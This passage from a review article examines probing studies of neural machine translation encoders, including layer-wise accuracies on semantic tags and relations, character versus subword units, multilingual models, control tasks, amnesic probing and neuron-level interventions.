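The embeddings do no better than choosing the most frequent tag for each word, which gives 82.0%. Layer 1 adds about 6 points. Layers 2 and 3 add nothing consistent, and layer 4 scores 0.2 to 0.9 points above layer 1, except in the Chinese model, where the two are equal. The 2020 article leaves out the Chinese model and reports that layer 4 helps with all target languages.

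The 2017 study found a slight opposite tendency for parts of speech. Averaged over the target languages, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 92.0% at layer 1 to 91.9% at layer 4, while semantic tagging accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.2%. But in the French and Spanish models, part-of-speech accuracy was also highest at layer 4. The contrast was clearer with encoders that read in both directions, where part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.8% and semantic tagging accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.9%.

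The results suggest that most information about fairly simple word meaning is present at layer 1 and that the top layer adds a little, mainly for certain kinds of tag. Discourse relations gained most, and tense, quantifiers, comparisons, and the distinction between roles ("boxer") and concepts ("wheel") also improved. The authors draw a stronger conclusion than these results support, that higher layers appear to be necessary even for fairly simple word meaning.

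The tag AND marks an "and" that joins short expressions, as in "murder and sabotage". The tag COO, a discourse relation, marks an "and" that joins clauses or sentences. One test sentence reports that rebel groups "said on Sunday they would not sign and insisted on changes". The correct tag for this "and" is COO, but the classifier predicted AND from the layer 1 vector and COO from the layer 4 vector.

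The main experiments in the 2017 study used encoders that read only from left to right. If this example came from one of them, the vector for "and" could not reflect "insisted", which comes later. The classifier would have had to rely on the words before "and", such as the verb "sign".

The examples also reveal errors in the labels. The paper prints six cases where layers 1 and 4 disagree over "and", and the label favors each layer in three of them. It describes one of the labels favoring layer 4 as probably wrong, since "and" joins only "lame gait" and "wrinkled skin". In two of the three cases where the label favors layer 1, "and" clearly joins clauses, so layer 4 was right. Correcting the labels would help layer 4 overall in this tiny sample, but such mistakes make it hard to be confident about gains of 0.2 points.

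The 2017 study discusses two exceptions among the tags that the 2020 article does not. Layer 1 was better than layer 4 for words expressing necessity, possibility or negation. There are only a few such words ("must", "may", "not"), so a classifier can memorize them. The exception for names is harder to explain. Layer 4 was not significantly better, although telling a person from a place seems like the kind of abstraction that higher layers should be good at. The authors suggest that many names were unknown to the model, or that it is bad at learning such classes.

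The same study qualifies the finding that the target language affects the encoder, because the effect seems to shrink as the training data grows. With 200,000 sentence pairs, close to the amount in the 2017 morphology study, the choice of target language changed accuracy by one or two points. With two million pairs, it changed accuracy by only about half a point, apart from Chinese, which gave slightly worse results.

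### Semantic relations

Semantic relations describe who does what to whom, where and for whose benefit. Belinkov and colleagues report two different sets of accuracies for them. In the text they give 85% for Czech and 80% for English, but their results table has 87.8% and 81.5%, against majority baselines of 63.1% and 57.3%. (For English semantic tags, the text has 91.4% and the table 93.4%.)

The discrepancy may arise because the tables show the best model of any kind. The 87.8% matches the score of a large multilingual model elsewhere in the article, and the 91.8% for Czech syntactic relations matches that of a smaller one, though the captions do not mention multilingual models. All the figures are far above the baselines, so the discrepancy matters little for the claim that the encoder represents semantic relations.

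The best single layer was layer 4 in the Czech–English and English–German models, and layer 3 in the English–Czech model. The relations that gained most and least from higher layers show more clearly than the syntactic results what distance can and cannot explain:

| Relation | Example | Average distance in words | Gain from higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | "works without his glasses" | 6.93 | Large |
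| Location | "a match in a foreign country" | 4.77 | Large |
| Direction | "a step from the wall" | 4.41 | Large |
| Beneficiary | "did it for their sake" | 4.40 | Large |
| Addressee | "gave the child a toy" | 3.69 | Large |
| Link to the preceding text | "Hence, I'm happy" | 7.73 | Almost none |
| Difference | "four days later" | 2.54 | Little or negative |
| Item in a list with "or" | | 2.22 | Little or negative |
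| Negation | "did not want to" | 2.17 | Little |
| Extent | "about" or "almost" with a quantity | 1.87 | Little or negative |

The five relations that gained most are all longer than the average of 3.34 words, and four of the five that gained least are shorter. The exception is the link to the preceding text, which has the longest distance in the table but hardly gains. As with "must" and "not", the authors explain that words such as "hence", "however" and "nevertheless" are few and nearly always have the same function, so a classifier can recognize them without sentence context. Higher layers seem to help when a relation is both distant and ambiguous.

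### Subwords and characters

Characters gave the best representations for morphology, but on both syntactic tasks subwords (BPE and Morfessor) beat characters. Characters in turn beat words, perhaps because word-based models cannot handle unknown words. Morfessor usually did best, possibly because its pieces correspond to grammatical units. On semantic relations, characters came last. On English semantic tags, characters and subwords were about equal.

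Distance is again the likely reason. The authors limited training sentences to 80 words for word-based models, and needed a limit of 400 to 550 characters to keep the same sentences for character-based models. An LSTM that reads characters must therefore carry information across several times as many steps to connect the same two words. The character models often failed on semantic relations between distant words, although they sometimes succeeded with words up to 12 positions apart. Rico Sennrich had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 without examining the models' internal representations, by testing whether they scored a correct translation higher than one with a deliberate error.

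Character models also start from a lower level, so they might just need more layers to get as far. To test this, the authors trained character models with a third layer:

| Task and language | Characters, two layers | Characters, three layers | Best subword model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations, Czech | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Syntactic relations, English | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Semantic relations, Czech | 84.3 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
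| Semantic relations, English | 78.9 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Semantic tags, English | 92.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The extra layer closes most of the gap between characters and subwords on syntactic relations, and a little under half of it on the semantic tasks. Subwords were only about one point better on syntax to begin with, so the result favors subwords but doesn't show that characters fail. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) similarly found subwords "slightly better" for syntax, while characters were better for morphology and more robust to noisy input.

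### Untrained networks and autoencoders

Accuracy might rise with depth even without training on translation, because any stack of LSTMs mixes information from different words, and labeling a relation requires information about two of them. To test this, the authors probed untrained networks with the same design and random weights for syntactic relations.

In the networks with random weights, layer 1 did better than layer 0, but accuracy then dropped sharply with each further layer. Stacking layers therefore cannot by itself explain why trained models improve above layer 1. Some of the gain from layer 0 to layer 1, however, comes from the architecture rather than training, because even random weights let a word's vector reflect its neighbors.

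The English autoencoder tests whether training on the same English text, without translating it, is enough to learn syntax and meaning. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6. At layer 4, however, its representations gave about 80% accuracy on syntactic relations, compared with 88% for the translation models, and the gap widened with each layer. On semantic tags, its accuracy fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4, about the same as choosing each word's most frequent tag. The Arabic autoencoder also did poorly on morphology.

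The autoencoder's accuracy on syntactic relations also rose with depth, but stayed below that of the translation models. Some of the improvement in higher layers therefore does not depend on translation. Because the autoencoder only has to copy its input, which is an easy task, the experiment doesn't show whether training on a harder one, such as predicting the next word, would improve accuracy as much as translation does.

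### Multilingual models

Finally, the article compares models for one language pair with models for several. The authors trained one multilingual model to translate German, Spanish, French and Czech into English, and another to translate English into all four. A code at the start of each sentence identified the language. Each language pair contributed about 2.5 million sentence pairs, and all the pairs in a model shared one encoder and one decoder. The authors also trained larger versions with vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 500. They conclude that multilingual models learn richer representations.

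For Czech and English, they report results for four models in each direction:

| Czech into English | BLEU | Morphology | Syntactic relations | Semantic relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 29.6 | 78.9 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Bilingual, larger | 29.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 84.6 |
| Multilingual | 30.0 | 82.1 | 91.8 | 86.8 |
| Multilingual, larger | 31.4 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 87.8 |

| English into Czech | BLEU | Morphology | Semantic relations |
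|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 22.3 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Bilingual, larger | 22.6 | 82.5 | 79.3 |
| Multilingual | 21.8 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Multilingual, larger | 23.7 | 84.6 | 81.4 |

The evidence is strongest for morphology. The multilingual Czech encoder beats the bilingual one of the same size by 3.2 points, and the larger multilingual encoder gains another 1.9. Size alone does not explain these gains, because the larger bilingual model did worse than the standard one. In the decoder, the multilingual model was better at Czech morphology only when it was larger, probably because generating four languages takes more capacity than encoding them.

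Syntax fits the claim less well. The standard multilingual model improves on the bilingual one by 1.2 points, but the larger one falls from 91.8% to 88.7%, the lowest score of the four, even though it translates best and scores highest on morphology and semantic relations. The authors do not comment on the drop, and they write that larger multilingual models bring small additional improvements in syntactic relations, which contradicts the table. The 88.7% may be a misprint.

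On semantic relations, the multilingual gain is 0.4 points for Czech and 2.4 for English. The English encoder improved even though the model's translations into Czech got slightly worse. It was also trained on up to four times as many English sentences as the bilingual encoder, so some of its gain may come from the extra English rather than from translating into more languages. A bilingual model trained on the same amount of English could separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

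## How the findings were tested and used

Belinkov and colleagues concede that their evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that a translation model relies on the linguistic information in its vectors. Other researchers raised the more basic doubt that a classifier's high score may reflect the network's design, or the classifier's own ability to learn the task, more than anything the translation model learned.

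### Untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared a two-layer LSTM with random weights to similar networks they had trained on different tasks. They wanted to measure how much an LSTM's design helps a classifier before the LSTM is trained. The table gives layer 1 accuracies. All the trained networks in the table learned from the same five million sentence pairs or from their English half.

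| Source of the vectors | Part of speech, all classifier data | Part of speech, 1% of the data | Supertags, all classifier data | Supertags, 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder | 91.8 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 64.6 |
| Translation into German | 95.9 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Language model, both directions | 96.2 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 |

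With all the classifier data, the untrained network gets about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the translation model. With 1% of the data, it falls below the baseline, while the translation model still does well. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to random weights preserving the identity of neighboring words, which lets a classifier with enough examples memorize word combinations and their tags. They checked this by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from a vector, and the untrained network did better than any trained one.

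The article tested untrained networks on syntactic relations but not on supertags. Its supertag classifier was trained on 41,586 sentences, about as many as Zhang and Bowman's full set, so comparing its score of 91.9% with the majority baseline of 72.1% probably makes the result look more impressive than it is. However, the classifier was linear, which made it less able to memorize than Zhang and Bowman's, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

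The untrained network's first layer beat its second by about three points on parts of speech, so layer 1's advantage for simple word-level labels may come partly from the way stacked LSTMs work. On supertags, the untrained network's first layer again did better, by two points, but the translation model in the table did slightly better at layer 2 (92.2% against 91.6%). Training on translation therefore seems to make the higher layer useful for syntax, as Belinkov and colleagues had argued.

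Other training tasks also have this effect, and language modeling can work better than translation. A bidirectional language model, which learns to predict words from the text before or after them, scored 92.5% on supertags after only one million sentences, more than the translation model reached with five million. Belinkov and colleagues note that in their own work a language model did worse than a translation model on semantic tags, scoring 86.0% against 90.1% in the companion paper on neurons by Dalvi and colleagues. But that language model read text in only one direction, while the translation encoder read it in both. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a language model that read in one direction scored about eight points lower on supertags than one that read in both.

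### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned to the classifier. They gave every word in the vocabulary a randomly chosen tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Receives" might always count as an adverb, for example. No representation should encode such labels, so a classifier can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a classifier's selectivity as the difference between two accuracies:

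$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They used vectors from ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models, and the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A classifier with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer hardly helped with the real tags but made the classifier much better at memorizing the random ones.

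This supports the article's switch to a linear classifier. But a linear classifier that learns 71% of random labels is still memorizing a lot, as Bisazza and Tump had also found with their meaningless yes-or-no labels.

Their comparison of layers is more troubling for the article. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had much higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Layer 1 may score higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognize. Belinkov and colleagues had argued that a stronger classifier rarely changes which representation does best, but the ranking could still differ under selectivity. In the article, layer 1's lead over layer 2 in morphology was often under a point, so the same explanation could apply. It is less likely to explain the advantage of characters over words, which reached 14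 points.

The article contains no control tasks. Hewitt and Liang's paper came out in September 2019, the month in which the journal accepted the article.

Researchers have since questioned whether control tasks measure the right thing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random part-of-speech labels with 74.5% accuracy, which made it seem unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed instead measuring how much information is needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This measure includes the classifier's complexity as well as its errors, so memorizing labels increases the total even when it leads to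 high accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), classifiers trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance level, while nearly all of those trained on real labels came close to 100%.

### Removing a property

Neither control shows whether a model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. They removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse it then predicted the hidden words. BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that uses attention to relate the words of a sentence instead of reading them one by one.

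To remove information about parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear classifier to predict them and then projected every vector onto the directions that the classifier did not use. If $W$ is the classifier's weight matrix, $P$ the projection and $h$ a vector, then $WPh = 0$, so the classifier's output no longer depends on $h$. They trained another classifier on the projected vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no new classifier beat always guessing the most frequent label by more than a point. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

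BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal. It was this high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property removed | Accuracy of a linear probe | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
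| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more frequent answer, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to rely on it. The drop to 7% for syntactic relations is less clear evidence, because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as damaging.

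Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, though six is a small sample. They also found that information may matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. When BERT could see the word, a probe could predict its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, the most important layers were layer 12 and those around layer 3. The article's ranking of layers therefore cannot show where a translation model uses morphology or syntax.

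The removal method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the removed property. It may also delete other information that correlates with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) disputes this use of classifiers altogether.

### Belinkov's review

Belinkov (2021) assessed these objections in *Probing Classifiers*, a review for *Computational Linguistics*, which had also published the article. He concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to justify, but that better controls allow relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene in the model.

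The article meets some of the standards Belinkov sets out. It includes lower and upper points of comparison, a linear classifier, and tests with untrained networks and autoencoders, but it lacks control tasks and interventions. Most of its conclusions compare layers, translation units or models, and Belinkov still considers this kind of claim defensible. The statement that translation models learn a "non-trivial amount" of linguistic information is harder to assess because it depends on the baseline.

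Belinkov also described an experiment he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A classifier could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. A translation model might likewise encode some grammatical features it does not need. But the morphology it learns is probably not all incidental, since autoencoders learned less morphology, and Bisazza and Tump's encoders learned more about gender when the target language required it.

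### Interventions on single neurons

The team behind the article had already carried out its own intervention. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov, Dalvi and three colleagues (2018) studied individual neurons, each a single number in the 500-number vector of the encoder's top layer.

They reasoned that if a neuron matters for translation, similar neurons should appear in models trained separately. They trained three models for each of five target languages, plus three autoencoders, on different parts of a United Nations corpus. One of their four methods scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another model:

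$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left| \rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}) \right|$$

Here $x_i^m$ stands for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over a set of words, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while setting the 50 lowest-ranked to zero lowered it by only 2 or 3. The ranking used no linguistic labels, so this evidence about which neurons matter for translation does not depend on a probing classifier.

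Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others had a grammatical function. In an English–Arabic model, one neuron tended to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative for "held", a past-tense verb with no "-ed" ending, but it was wrongly positive for plural nouns such as "videos". Models with other target languages had neurons that correlated strongly with it. The correlations were weaker for Chinese, which does not mark tense on verbs, and weakest for the autoencoders.

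Bau and colleagues then changed the activations of such neurons to see whether the translation changed too. According to Belinkov and colleagues, this worked fairly well for tense but less well for gender and number. The tense result is the most direct evidence from this group that a translation model uses a property researchers can read from its vectors. The model may still use gender and number despite the weaker results, because it may spread that information over many neurons.

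### Dalvi's work on neurons

Dalvi was first author of the companion paper on neurons, with Durrani and Sajjad as equal contributors. Dalvi and colleagues started from linguistic labels and looked for the neurons a linear classifier relies on to predict them. For each label, they ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They took the top neurons that together made up a small share of the total absolute weight, then raised the share step by step. With invented weights of 5, −3, 1 and 1, the first neuron would account for 50% of the total and the first two for 80%.

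Such a ranking is useful only if the classifier does not divide the weight arbitrarily among similar neurons. To prevent this, the paper adds two penalties to the training loss, one that pushes most weights toward zero and another that keeps groups of correlated neurons together. At the chosen strength, the penalties lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%.

Dalvi and his coauthors tested their rankings of neurons by keeping only the top or bottom ones and measuring the classifier's accuracy again. They also set neurons to zero in the translation model. Broad categories such as verbs and locations involved many neurons, while small, closed ones such as determiners ("the") and coordinating conjunctions ("and", "but") involved few. A layer's accuracy cannot show this difference, since two properties with the same score may be stored very differently.

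The team released its code as NeuroX, an open-source toolkit that also includes the analysis code for the 2020 article. Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad followed it with a NeuroX library in 2023. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) deals with a problem already visible in the work by Bau and colleagues, where different methods picked out different neurons. Two of Bau and colleagues' methods tended to select neurons that track position, while the other two tended to select neurons that carry information about word identity.

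### Transformers and large language models

Transformers were replacing LSTMs in machine translation by the time the article appeared. Belinkov and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Transformer translation models by Alessandro Raganato and Jörg Tiedemann, who found parts of speech and shallow syntax in the lower layers and semantic tags in the higher ones. This matches the results of Belinkov and colleagues, although they found no clear separation between syntax and meaning.

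Research on language models suggests a similar but more detailed order. According to the summary in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), BERT and GPT-2 represent word forms in their lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. But in the article's four-layer LSTMs, the top layer usually represented syntax best. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that a translation model may keep more information about syntax and meaning in its final layer because translation may depend on them more closely than language modeling does.

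In newer models such as Llama and OLMo, the shift from surface features to abstract ones seems to happen earlier, in the early to middle layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a growing consensus that large language models process syntax before meaning, and partly confirms it with a geometric method instead of trained classifiers. The broad order thus appears to hold outside LSTMs, but the layers where the shift happens depend on the model.

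*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, examined 147 probing studies of Transformer language models and found that 85% of them recovered syntactic information. The review contrasts this with tests of the models' behavior, in which models clearly handle some syntactic phenomena better than others. Whether syntax can be recovered from a model's vectors is evidently a poor guide to how well the model will apply it.

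### Influence and practical use

Zhang and Bowman cited the team's 2017 morphology study for the claim that encoders learn more morphology than decoders, and used it to justify studying only encoders. By then, Belinkov's thesis had corrected that result. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the 2017 study in its references, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the companion paper on neurons. In his review, Belinkov cites the 2020 article itself as a guide to choosing translation models for particular languages.

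In "On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models," Dalvi and his coauthors suggested that developers could choose between characters and subwords based on a language's morphology and word order, or on whether the texts have short or long sentences. They also proposed combining layers when reusing a translation model's vectors for other tasks, and training particular layers on additional linguistic tasks. They recommended more capacity for multilingual models.

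The advice about translation units should be applied cautiously, because the units that gave the best morphological tagging often did not give the best translations. In 2021 Belinkov could name only a few cases where probing had helped improve a model. One came from Dalvi, whose 2020 analysis of redundancy in language models led to a more efficient way of adapting them to new tasks. Another group redesigned a question-answering model based on the finding that lower layers handle local information. The redesigned model's lower layers process the question and the passage separately, and only its higher layers combine them.
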